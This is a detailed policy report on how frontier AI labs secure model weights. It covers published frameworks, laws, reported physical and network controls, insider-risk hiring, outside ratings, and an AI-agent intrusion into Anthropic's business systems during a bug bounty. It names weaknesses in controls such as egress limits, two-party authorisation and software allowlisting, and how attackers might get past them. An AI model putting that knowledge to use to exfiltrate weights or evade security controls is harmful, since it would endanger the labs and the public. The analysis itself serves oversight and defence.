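OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and rewrote it in April 2025. The framework sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels, High and Critical. A model with High capability needs security controls that meet a High standard. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate controls.

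OpenAI first treated a model, ChatGPT agent, as High in biology in July 2025, so its High security standard should have applied since then. AI Lab Watch finds the standard too vague to tell whether a company meets it, and notes that OpenAI doesn't name the attackers the standard is meant to stop. Anthropic wrote down its exclusions, which makes them easier to criticise.

OpenAI's promise to halt at Critical is stronger on paper than any unconditional promise Anthropic still makes, but the trigger is distant. For AI research, the trigger is either a superhuman research agent or a sustained fivefold speed-up, with an advance that took about five months in 2024 taking four weeks. Like the old Anthropic policy, the framework has an escape clause. If a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require".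 To do so, OpenAI must announce the change, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the rival.

Google DeepMind introduced its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. In February 2025 it added a recommended security level for each dangerous ability, using RAND's scale. The levels range from SL2 to SL4, with SL4 for AI that does nearly all AI research without people. The use of RAND's scale makes this framework the easiest to compare with an outside standard. But the levels are only recommendations, and Google DeepMind writes that its adoption of them "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". AI Lab Watch found no details that would make the plans credible and no mechanism for holding the company to them.

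In its Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, Meta promises to stop developing a model that poses a critical risk. A small number of experts would keep access, and Meta would protect the model against hacking and theft "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". The words "commercially practicable" allow Meta to decide that adequate protection costs too much. Theft also mattered less to Meta than to its rivals at the time, because Meta gave away the weights of its main models.

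xAI's wording moved in the other direction. In a draft from February 2025, it said that it intended to have security good enough to prevent its important model information from being "stolen by a motivated non-state actor". In August 2025 it said that it had achieved this, but published no evidence with the claim. That same month it sued its former engineer over the alleged theft of the Grok files, and an engineer with a new job at a competitor is a motivated non-state actor. If the allegation is true and the files were important, xAI's protection had failed shortly before the company declared it sufficient.

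| Promise | Trigger | Later change | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: ASL-3, to stop most thieves | Model significantly helps people with basic training to make weapons of mass harm | Exception for insiders with access to weight systems, May 2025 | In force; states that target the company remain out of scope |
| Anthropic: ASL-4, to stop states | AI dramatically speeds up AI progress | Became an industry recommendation, February 2026 | Withdrawn before the trigger; limited promises that depend on rivals |
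| OpenAI: High security controls | High capability | Expanded in April 2025 | Should apply since July 2025; no attackers named |
| OpenAI: halt development until Critical controls are specified | Critical capability | Escape clause if a rival is less careful | Controls undefined in the 2025 framework |
| Google DeepMind: SL2 to SL4 | A different ability for each level | Levels added in February 2025 | Recommendations that may depend on other companies |
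| Meta: protection as far as practicable | Critical risk | None considered here | Promise in the 2025 framework |
| xAI: stop motivated non-state thieves | None; applies to current models | Intention became a claim of success, August 2025 | Claimed without published evidence |

None of these companies has unconditionally promised to stop a state that targets it. The closest they come is OpenAI's promise to halt and Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's recommendations of SL4, all of which depend in some way on what rivals do.

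### What the law requires

Of these jurisdictions, only the European Union has a law that directly requires a level of protection. Article 55(1)(d) of the EU AI Act requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the most capable general-purpose models and their physical infrastructure. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. The duty has applied since August 2025.

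"Adequate" is vague, so the EU published a Code of Practice in July 2025 that companies can follow to show that they comply. A company that signs must name the attackers its security is meant to stop, including outsiders who don't work for states, insiders and any others it expects. It must then adopt suitable measures, which for unreleased weights include keeping a register of every device and location that holds them, encrypting them in storage and restricting physical access. A model is exempt if a more capable one is already free to download.

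The Code lets each company decide how capable its expected attackers are, which is what separates SL3 from SL5. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole Code, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign but must still meet the legal duty in some other way.

Anthropic's exception for sophisticated insiders seems to conflict with the Code, which names insiders as a threat, but it doesn't prove a breach. The Code doesn't require a company to stop every kind of insider, and Anthropic addresses its legal duties in a separate compliance framework. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies under these rules up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. No fine over weight security is known, but four months is too short a time for that to show that companies comply.

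California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. Large frontier developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from insiders and outsiders. They must follow the framework and may not make materially false statements about it. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. This gives voluntary promises some legal force, but a company may still weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A change like Anthropic's exception for insiders would be lawful if the company explained it.

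SB 53 also requires companies to report critical safety incidents to California, usually within 15 days. The theft of weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. If a government quietly copied a model for its own laboratories, the company might never have to report the theft, even if it discovered it at once. In its June 2026 proposal for legislation, Anthropic (2026) defines a critical safety incident more broadly, to include any unauthorised exfiltration of a covered model's weights. Under such a rule, officials would hear sooner about thefts that labs have noticed.

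New York's RAISE Act resembles California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought the two closer before she signed it in December 2025. It requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours, but it doesn't set a required level of security. The state can't enforce it until it takes effect on January 1, 2027. In California, no penalty for poorly protecting model weights appears to be public.

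California nearly adopted a stricter rule in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have required developers to protect covered models, not only to describe their protections. The protection had to be reasonable given the risks, including the risk from sophisticated attackers. Courts would have had to decide what counted as reasonable protection against foreign government hackers, probably after something had gone wrong.

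The US federal government has no general rule about how well a lab must protect its models. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers of the most powerful models to report how they protected their weights, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Earlier that month, the Biden administration had issued a rule that would have controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models and set security conditions for some foreign data centres. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

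The defence authorisation act for 2026 directs the Pentagon to develop security requirements for the AI it buys, including protections against insider threats and theft. These requirements could eventually lead to a real level of protection, but only at companies that want to sell to the military. The voluntary guidelines that NIST is preparing for data centres could also become important if contracts or later laws refer to them.

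### Whether companies need compulsion

AI Lab Watch argues that companies won't reach SL5 by themselves, because a lab that adopted it alone would fall behind. Labs might adopt it if they knew that every competitor was doing the same, but they can't see each other's defences, so each will reasonably suspect the others of doing less.

How long a lab can keep its lead under strict security depends heavily on how much the security slows it down. Suppose a lab is three months ahead of a rival that works at the same speed, and strict security slows it by the 10% that Aschenbrenner assumed. The lead would last two and a half years. With a 30% slowdown, it would last only ten months. No lab has published measurements showing which figure is closer, so a lab that refuses to accept the slowdown may be avoiding a serious problem or a fairly small one.

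Another argument for legally requiring security is that much of the harm from a theft falls on other people. Suppose, hypothetically, that a theft would cost the lab $1 billion and everyone else $10 billion, and that a security measure would reduce the chance of theft by ten percentage points. The measure is worth $100 million to the lab but $1.1 billion to society. If it costs $300 million, a lab that counts only its own losses won't buy it. The gap between those two values is likely to be large for a model that could help someone cause a catastrophe.

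Opponents of a mandate can point out that labs already have strong reasons to protect their most valuable property, and that Anthropic introduced ASL-3 without a law. AI Lab Watch concedes that strong security might make a company the US government's preferred supplier. These incentives probably explain much of the security labs have, but not why a lab would accept a heavy burden to stop the last few attackers, whom ASL-3 leaves out.

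A harder objection to a mandate is that nobody has yet shown that a lab can train and sell frontier models at SL5. A law requiring SL5 immediately would in effect ban that work, and a ban in one country would leave the work to developers elsewhere. A rigid list of controls could also force labs to keep using methods that AI-assisted attackers have learned to defeat.

AI Lab Watch suggests a partial answer, also proposed by the SL5 Task Force: labs should first become able to switch to SL5 quickly. By its estimate, reaching SL5 takes a couple of years even for a lab willing to pay heavily for speed. A law could require the slow preparations first and delay the restrictions that slow daily work until a model needed them. The company would still bear some cost, but it wouldn't have to slow its research years in advance.

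Without the government's help with vetting and restricted equipment, a legal mandate would also not be enough. It would mostly produce paperwork and fines. If the government offered that help without a mandate, labs could accept the useful parts and decline anything that slowed them down, which is roughly what their present frameworks already allow.

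## Reported measures in offices and data centres

In their frameworks, the labs promise a level of protection but mostly don't describe the locks, software and staff meant to provide it. Anthropic has published a fairly detailed account of its controls. Public knowledge of the other companies' controls comes mainly from journalists, and much of it from two Financial Times articles that relied largely on unnamed sources.

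### OpenAI's tents, doors and offline computers

The first article on these measures appeared in July 2025. OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*, which reproduces that article's opening lines, attributes the information to several people close to the company and mentions stricter staff vetting. OpenAI had been tightening security since 2024 and sped up after DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. However, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, the company said that no single incident had prompted the changes and that it was spending more on security in general. DeepSeek was accused of distillation, which needs only a customer account, so none of the office measures could have prevented it.

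The best-known measure is "tenting", a form of compartmentalisation in which only people cleared for a project may see its code and data or talk about it. McKay reports in *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* that while OpenAI was developing its o1 reasoning model, codenamed Strawberry, only cleared employees could discuss it in shared parts of the office. Tenting hinders a spy who works elsewhere in the company, or a hacker who has taken over the account of someone outside the project, but not a project member who has been recruited as a spy.

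OpenAI soon made the tents less rigid but kept them. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) quotes one person who told the Financial Times, "It got very tight – you either had everything or nothing." The same person said the company was gradually letting more people in on the things they needed without letting them in on everything else.

Some areas of the offices also required a fingerprint scan. A scanner stops an intruder with a stolen badge, but not an employee who has permission to enter the room. One at the entrance would also have prevented the deception in the Google case, where a colleague scanned Linwei Ding's badge while he was in China.

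OpenAI's network reportedly followed a deny-by-default rule, under which a computer can't connect to the outside unless someone has approved the connection. Office networks usually allow most outgoing connections. The rule makes it harder for a hacker who has got in to send data out, though the hacker may be able to misuse an approved connection.

Accounts of OpenAI's offline computers differ. SiliconANGLE writes that the company had air-gapped parts of its infrastructure, and McKay writes that it kept its most sensitive technology on computers that never go online. The Decoder describes systems that stay offline unless someone approves internet access, which would mean they are not air-gapped. A model on sale has to stay online, so any air-gapped computers probably hold unreleased work. McKay and The Decoder both mention tighter security at data centres but give few details.

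The Financial Times returned to the subject in November 2026, and its article is better evidence that the tents lasted. As Constantin summarises it, OpenAI walls off parts of its offices with "tented spaces" and turnstiles, and keeps private and public meeting rooms in separate areas with different access rules. The 2025 accounts mostly described a rule about who could know what, and by 2026 OpenAI was apparently also using separate rooms to enforce it. The newspaper's source for OpenAI's plans was one person familiar with them. In its statement, OpenAI said it takes protecting its technology seriously but did not confirm any particular measure.

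### What OpenAI's staff could still read

A Reuters investigation published the same month, carried by AsiaOne as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), is less flattering. Five people familiar with the company said that anyone with access to its code could see details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single shared repository, and much of its research documentation on the code-hosting service GitHub and the chat service Slack. Some staff had been raising concerns since before the launch of ChatGPT.

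This seems to conflict with the account of tents that restricted access to code, but both could be true. The five people were partly describing the past, and OpenAI may have put only a few projects in tents. The company replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository contains no model weights. One of the five agreed that OpenAI had restricted access to sensitive work.

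In a case reported in September 2026, researchers from the security start-up Hacktron reached the shared repository in less than 72 hours, according to Plumb (2026) in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful*. They stopped before reading any source code, so the case doesn't show whether they could have seen the contents of a tent.

The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred thieves, but AsiaOne points out that AI agents can now search it. According to a court filing, the engineer accused of bugging a conference room at OpenAI used an internal AI tool to find out which OpenAI officials were likely to attend meetings with Saudi ministers. He has pleaded not guilty.

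Thibault Sottiaux, a senior OpenAI executive, has since taken charge of securing the company's internal systems, according to two of Reuters' sources. One of them said he reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to security in August 2026. On November 2 the company announced a security "sprint" with outside researchers. *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the researchers include people from Cathedral, the start-up that had got into some of Anthropic's business systems. Reuters published its investigation a day after the announcement, which may have been partly a response to it.

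Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote on X under his own name that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that, in a dispute over test environments, executives similarly told two worried employees that testing had to go ahead quickly to meet release dates. OpenAI's spokesperson, Elana Widmann, told Reuters that the company invests heavily in stopping insiders, criminals and states, and that its recent actions show its security programme is working. OpenAI did find the recorder, which counts in its favour.

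### Anthropic's controls around the weights

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) is much more detailed than any press report on OpenAI. It mentions more than 100 new controls and explains a few of them. Because Anthropic is describing its own security, the report is better evidence of what the company installed than of how well the controls work.

Anthropic considers its egress limits the most experimental of its main controls. They are meant to slow a thief who has got past everything else. To set them, the company had to learn what data normally left, which also made suspicious transfers easier to detect. In May 2025 the limits were "preliminary". Anthropic expected them to eventually become low enough that a thief would struggle to copy the weights unnoticed, which implies that they weren't yet. It did not publish a figure for the limits.

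Access to model weights requires two-party authorisation. An employee has to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. This hinders both a hacker with one stolen account and an insider acting alone. Its weakness is that the second person may approve a trusted colleague's request without much thought.

Anthropic allows only approved programs to run on company laptops, which can block malware that ordinary antivirus software doesn't recognise. It claims only that this control and the monitoring software block "less sophisticated malware", which fits a standard meant to stop criminals. A state with a zero-day exploit for an approved program could probably get round the control.

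Anthropic requires changes to the code that protects the weights to have extra review and a cryptographic signature showing who made them, which makes it harder for an intruder to add a back door. Claude helps review routine changes, which saves time, but if it consistently misses some kind of problem, many reviews could be affected at once. Anthropic also sets up decoy files or systems that nobody has an honest reason to open, so any attempt to use one raises an alarm. Its offices have several layers of security, rules for guests and procedures for destroying old storage devices.

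About 5.2% of Anthropic's employees worked in security or related roles when it published the report, just inside the 5–10% it had expected to need. The company also acknowledged gaps in its controls, and its plans included "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls". Most large companies have such exceptions because some old systems or urgent jobs don't fit the rules. Anthropic did not say how many it had or whether any affected access to the model weights, where a single exception could matter a great deal.

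There is little later evidence. According to Constantin, Anthropic told the Financial Times in November 2026 that it has strict vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring, so its general approach seems to continue. The August 2026 risk report adds little because of its redactions. The 2025 report suggested that weights might eventually have to move to air-gapped networks, and the prototypes the company reported in October 2026 are a step towards that.

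Anthropic also requires partners that host its models to have equivalent protections, including defences against their own insiders. The unauthorised use of Mythos Preview through a contractor in April 2026 shows why a lab would want such a rule. The contractor may not have hosted the model, and nobody is known to have reached the weights, so the incident doesn't prove that the rule failed.

### Spy-catchers and false applicants

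Anthropic and OpenAI have both been hiring people to catch spies. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) gives figures that Reuters compiled from Revelio Labs, which tracks employment data. Anthropic hired nine people for counterintelligence work in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 by mid-November 2026. OpenAI's hires rose from nine in 2025 to 22 in 2026.

These counts come from outside the companies. The Chinese business site Huxiu reports the same numbers in *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), but uses a word that can also refer to job openings. Without knowing how fast each company's total workforce grew, we also can't tell how much these people's share of it has increased.

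Some of the recruits come from intelligence and law enforcement. Constantin reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA, but doesn't say how many people or for which jobs. Aristedes Mahairas, OpenAI's head of corporate security since August 2025, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Paul Nakasone, a former director of the NSA, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. In 2025 Anthropic appointed David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA, and Dave Luber, a former cybersecurity director at the NSA, to an advisory council. Such appointments are public and easy to confirm, but board members and advisers don't do the daily work of monitoring who has access to what.

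Huxiu describes an OpenAI advertisement for a senior investigator who would piece together evidence from logs, access records, public sources and interviews, and would also check suppliers. Applicants need at least eight years' experience and a US security clearance, and the base salary is $230,400 to $500,000. In early 2024 OpenAI had advertised for an insider-risk investigator with three years' experience, at $140,000 to $275,000. Anthropic is seeking an engineer to track hacking groups that target AI labs, and has another role that involves sensitive interviews about internal risks. The advertisements do not show whether the companies have filled these roles. Christopher Falkenberg, a former Secret Service agent who now runs a security firm, told Reuters that demand for experienced people exceeds supply.

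Investigators are useful against a theft that the company's systems have recorded but nobody has noticed, as happened at Google with Ding's early uploads.

In the filing it made before listing its shares, Anthropic mentioned applicants with false identities, and it expects such attempts to continue. Vetting is supposed to catch these applicants. The company also warns that states and competitors could put pressure on employees after they join, which a background check at hiring can't detect. That is a good reason to keep watching employees for signs of trouble, and it means the monitoring has to include people who have done nothing wrong.

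Senior executives are harder to watch. Huxiu reports that security teams usually have no veto over them, and that about 90% of companies ignore the risk of a spy getting close to an executive. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, recommended in Fortune that companies teach executives to recognise manipulation and give colleagues a way to intervene when the boss won't listen. His advice was reported a week after Nvidia's chief executive admitted to an affair with a woman suspected of spying for China. Nvidia's board does not think the company lost any secrets, and China denies espionage.

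### Closed buildings and surrendered phones

Meta has put its Superintelligence Lab in a building in Menlo Park, California, that other staff cannot enter. Even senior vice-presidents need advance approval, according to Constantin's summary of the Financial Times. The separation reduces overheard conversations and makes unfamiliar people easier to notice. It resembles a small-scale isolation plan, except that the researchers still go home to the same city each evening.

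The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2025 that Safe Superintelligence, the company Ilya Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI, required job candidates to leave their phones in a container that blocks wireless signals before entering the office. This prevents visitors from using their phones to record conversations or photograph screens, and keeps out phones that someone else has hacked. The company would also need to search visitors for purpose-built recorders, which are much smaller than phones and easier to hide.

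### Travel limits on Chinese researchers

Chinese companies and officials have reportedly restricted researchers' movements more directly than any American lab has. In March 2025 The Information reported, citing three people familiar with DeepSeek, that executives had stopped some research staff from travelling abroad freely. NDTV, summarising that report, added that DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, was holding key employees' passports. The Decoder noted that nobody had confirmed whether management or the government had imposed the restrictions, or how many of DeepSeek's roughly 130 employees they covered.

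By 2026, people doing important AI work in China, including some at Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed government approval to leave the country, according to unnamed Bloomberg sources cited by Information Age. Officials reportedly chose whom to restrict by the importance of their work as well as by seniority. The companies did not respond to requests for comment.

Bloomberg reported in September that the travel limits had spread to some families. A Taiwanese account, 黃's *怕都跑去美國？* (2026), says the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives now need permission even for short trips. It adds that the rule is not a total ban and that it is unclear whether it covers the families of all restricted staff. Published regulations in force since September 15 also let China stop citizens from leaving if they have broken export-control or technology-transfer rules in a way that could endanger industrial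 or technological security. These regulations are firmer evidence than anonymous remarks, but they don't require every AI researcher to ask permission to travel.

These travel limits are much less strict than the rules at Los Alamos, where the authorities controlled the scientists' daily contacts. A DeepSeek researcher who can't go to California can presumably still live at home, use a phone and meet anyone in Hangzhou. The limits don't require the computers to be any more isolated either. They do hinder recruitment by foreign companies and meetings with foreign spies abroad. This makes some sense for DeepSeek, which gives away the weights of its main models, because its remaining secrets are largely in its researchers' heads and a rival could get them by hiring the researchers. Keeping relatives at home also gives a traveller a strong reason to return.

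By comparison, the SL5 Task Force's draft for American labs would make people in sensitive jobs report their travel. The Chinese approach may drive away some of the people it is meant to keep. According to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026), Bloomberg suggested that ambitious specialists might have to choose between staying in China and leaving early in their careers. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that China had done well at bringing talent home, but that the returns "might be one way journeys". A researcher working abroad who expects to be unable to leave again may decide not to return.

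### Signs that the measures lasted

Newspapers are more likely to report that a company has added a restriction than that it has dropped one, and the company has no reason to announce that it has weakened its security. A control last mentioned in 2025 may or may not still be in use.

| Measure | Source | Latest public sign |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: tents | Anonymous, 2025 and 2026 | Adjusted by July 2025; "tented spaces" in use in November 2026 |
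| OpenAI: fingerprint scans | Anonymous, 2025 | Not confirmed since; turnstiles reported in 2026 |
| OpenAI: offline systems and blocked connections | Anonymous, 2025 | Not confirmed since |
| OpenAI: restricted code and research notes | Company and anonymous, 2026 | Tightened; outsiders reached the shared repository |
| Anthropic: egress limits | Company, 2025 | Preliminary in 2025; strength never published |
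| Anthropic: two-party authorisation | Company, 2025 | No reported bypass; the company admitted exceptions to its controls in general |
| Anthropic: vetting and insider monitoring | Company, 2026 | In use in November 2026; hiring increased |
| Meta: closed building | Financial Times, 2026 | In use in November 2026 |
| Safe Superintelligence: phone rule | Press report, 2025 | Not confirmed since |
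| China: travel limits | Anonymous, 2025 and 2026 | Extended to some families in September 2026 |

The evidence of lasting use is strongest for the tents and the travel limits, because separate reports more than a year apart describe each. Both were also adapted or extended after they took effect. The egress limit would probably do more than either to stop a theft of weights, but outsiders know least about its current state.

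### Effects on staff

SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI's "tents", which restrict who can discuss a project, made it harder for teams to work together and slowed development. One person complained of having "everything or nothing", a result of badly set limits that a company can correct. Even with well-set limits, people still work beside colleagues whose projects they can't ask about.

Monitoring staff also casts suspicion on innocent people, who are likely to outnumber the spies it catches because spies are rare. Suppose a lab has 5,000 employees, five of whom are spies, and its software flags 90% of spies and 1% of everyone else. It will flag four or five spies and about 50 innocent people, so more than nine in ten of those flagged will be innocent. An investigator can clear most of them discreetly, but only by looking through their records. Huxiu reports that some security officers also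 want to check finances and social contacts, and even use lie-detector tests. It also reports that OpenAI dismissed three researchers after a leak investigation. The dismissals would make other staff more careful about what they tell journalists, whether or not they would deter spies.

Suspicion may fall most heavily on foreigners. Two days after the US Justice Department announced the arrest of the OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, the conservative site Hot Air published Sexton's *How Many Foreign Workers at US AI Firms Are Spies?* (2026). The headline is evidence of suspicion among commentators, but not of how labs treat their foreign staff. Labs do have to consider citizenship for jobs that require a US security clearance, which are closed to nearly everyone who isn't an American citizen.

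Nationality is a poor way to find spies. Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba inside US intelligence, was an American. If nearly half of top AI researchers come from China, a lab that treated them all as suspects would closely watch many loyal people, and might make them less willing to report an approach from a foreign government. Their reports are one of the few ways a lab can learn of such an approach before anything is stolen.

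## Outside assessments of how secure the labs are

A lab's list of security controls doesn't show whether they would stop a capable thief. A few outsiders have tried to judge this, some by comparing a lab with a published standard and others by trying to break in.

### The December 2026 ratings

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to hackers working for China and other states. Two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that both companies were at or just below SL3, a security level RAND designed to stop criminal syndicates and insiders (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*).

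Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied security at both companies, said on the record that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, who worked on insiders at the NSA before becoming US deputy national security adviser, complained that the labs' spending on security doesn't match what they say about the risks, and said they "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Her criticism is about priorities and would apply even if both companies were fully at SL3.

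Anthropic disputed the characterisation of the reviews. It said RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems. If so, the reviewers presumably worked from published documents, press reports and perhaps conversations with staff. It isn't publicly known what method they used or whether OpenAI gave them more access.

Reviewers without inside access can miss controls that a lab keeps secret. For example, Anthropic has never published how tight its egress limits are, and a strict cap would count in its favour. But reviewers can also miss weaknesses. Anthropic admitted in 2025 that its controls had exceptions and bypasses, which outsiders can't count. Anthropic's objection therefore makes the rating less certain, but it doesn't show that the rating is too low.

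Outsiders can make parts of the comparison without access to the labs. RAND's SL3 covers insiders, but Anthropic's security standard excludes the employees best placed to steal the weights. Anthropic therefore doesn't commit to SL3 even on paper, although its actual controls may be better than the standard requires. By Anthropic's own figures, about 5.2% of its employees worked in security or related roles in May 2025. That is above the 5% RAND asks for at SL3, though RAND might not count all the related roles.

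The phrase "at or just below" covers a wide range, since a lab could be just below SL3 because of one missing measure or a dozen. RAND intends SL3 to stop attackers without state backing. A lab that falls short of it has only reached SL2, which RAND designed for opportunistic professionals, so a well-organised syndicate or a resentful engineer might get through. This weakens Mehta's reassurance, in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, that existing safeguards may work against criminals and others without state backing.

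All the published accounts are based on one newspaper article, which Reuters said it couldn't verify independently. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) gives the same rating as Faisal, which is good evidence of what the newspaper wrote but not further evidence that the rating is correct. The summary above Mehta's article wrongly calls SL3 "required", since no law obliges a lab to reach any of RAND's levels. Rosen's statement is stronger evidence than the anonymous ones because she is named. However, it isn't clear what she was able to see, and if she relied on the same reviews as the two unnamed people, their statements and hers count as a single piece of evidence.

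According to Mehta, Rosen wants the labs to isolate their systems from outside networks, tighten control over suppliers and restrict what employees can reach. RAND expects a lab to have restricted employees' access by SL3, but full isolation and the strictest supplier rules belong to higher levels, so her changes would take the labs well past the standard they are said to have missed. She also wants the government to give the labs classified threat assessments and specialist expertise. The assessments would help because a lab can't sensibly choose between SL4 and SL5 without knowing how badly a state wants its model, which an intelligence agency might know.

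The ratings cover only weights. Two days before the article appeared, the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption. Those discoveries are unusually dangerous research insights, and a spy might be able to smuggle one out in a few pages. The NSA says adversaries are already storing encrypted data in the hope of reading it later, so a stolen discovery could expose messages sent years ago. RAND has a separate scale for protecting ideas, but there appears to be no public rating of any lab on it.

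### Safety grades and the unrated labs

No comparable rating of Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI seems to be public. The closest is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, had seven experts grade nine companies. The July edition gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. The experts used public material and company questionnaires collected up to June 3. xAI was among the companies that didn't return a questionnaire.

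These grades are not measures of security. None of the index's 37 indicators is named for protection against theft. The closest cover rewards for people who report flaws and how a company generally handles the risks it has identified. Another ten cover information sharing, where a lab would earn little credit for excellent defences it kept secret. xAI failed in large part because there was no sign of a meaningful safety team and its tests for dangerous abilities had gaps, so it could have good protection against theft and still fail.

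The index supports Neuberger's complaint in a general way. The Future of Life Institute writes that the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI make reassuring public statements that don't match how their companies behave, so the companies' commitments are an unreliable guide to what they do. It also finds that the labs' safety frameworks sometimes lack independent audits. Both points apply to security, where outsiders can check even less.

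AI Lab Watch's criticisms of the OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks also rely on public documents, but they address lab security more directly. They assess the labs' promises, though, and how precise a promise is doesn't show how strong the defences are. Lisa Thiergart's SL5 Task Force has more inside knowledge because its members include lab security staff. Its draft standard aims for SL5 in 2028 or 2029, a schedule that would make little sense if a lab had already reached that level.

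The best outside evidence about Google's security is probably still the record of Linwei Ding's case, in which prosecutors reconstructed what the company's logs and cameras had captured. That record is unusually detailed, but it describes Google's defences in 2022 and 2023. xAI says it can stop motivated thieves who don't work for a state, but no outsider is known to have tested the claim. The lack of ratings for these labs is no reason to think they are safer than the two the Financial Times named.

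### Cathedral's intrusion into Anthropic

*AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that four former staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the disbanded cost-cutting office associated with Elon Musk, founded the security start-up Cathedral in 2026. Cathedral ran AI agents against Anthropic under the company's bug-bounty programme, which lets outsiders test its systems and report flaws. According to a draft report that the Washington Post reviewed and described on October 26, the agents got in within 12 hours through business software that Anthropic buys from other companies.

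凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Post's article, gives the fullest account of what Cathedral reached. It lists meeting records, details of salaries and job offers, and Slack conversations about advanced AI models. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited part of its sales, personnel and IT systems. These held business contacts for some customers and partners, and basic records of user accounts.

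Anthropic says Cathedral did not reach customers' messages to Claude, Claude's replies, source code or model weights. Nothing reported from Cathedral's draft contradicts this. But Cathedral says it kept its access to data to an absolute minimum, so not reaching the weights is weak evidence that it couldn't have.

The best evidence in Anthropic's favour is its statement that Cathedral first spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software. The 12 hours may therefore have been counted only from when the agents turned to the outside tools. Anthropic also says that its monitoring flagged "some of Cathedral's activity" before the start-up reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. The word "some" suggests that other activity went unnoticed. The company found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws. It disabled the affected software until the suppliers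 confirmed a repair, and informed federal officials.

In its draft, Cathedral describes a severe mismatch between new methods of attack and the defences around America's most sensitive technology, and calls the intrusion a warning to American companies. Anthropic says the draft exaggerates the intrusion's consequences for national security.

Anthropic also accuses Cathedral of not fully following the bug-bounty programme's rules and of not disclosing everything it did inside the company's systems. Cathedral says it followed good research practice by touching as little data as possible. That doesn't really answer the second accusation, because a researcher can touch very little data and still leave things out of the report. As Chowdhary notes, nobody independent has settled which account is right.

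Both companies had an interest in how serious the intrusion looked. Cathedral sells security tools, has raised $160 million at a valuation of $1.4 billion, and has contracts with at least three federal agencies. One of its founders, Gavin Kliger, had been the Pentagon's chief data officer and took part in official exercises on what would happen if a foreign power obtained a frontier lab's research. People familiar with the test told the Post that Cathedral wanted to draw attention to the labs' security problems, and a dramatic result served that purpose. Anthropic was about to go public, which gave it a reason to play the intrusion down.

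The harshest comment came from an unnamed Trump administration official quoted in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026). The official said that since "a bunch of kids" with a new company had hacked Anthropic, the Chinese might not be far behind. That is a fair inference about Anthropic's business systems, but the official isn't neutral, because the administration hires Cathedral and had fallen out with Anthropic earlier in the year over military use of its models.

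Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, read the draft at the Post's request and took a middle position. He thought Cathedral had found a significant problem. He said outside applications connected to a company's systems are a risk everywhere and hard to manage, but Anthropic could have done better. 凤凰网 adds that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, had already criticised the company for relying on ordinary commercial software and for discussing such a dangerous technology on Slack. Cathedral's agents read some of those discussions a few weeks later.

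### What a break-in can establish

A successful intrusion proves that a particular weakness existed, which reading a lab's policies cannot do, but it doesn't prove that the weakness gave access to the model weights. Anthropic keeps the weights behind further controls, including two-party authorisation, and Cathedral is not known to have tested those controls.

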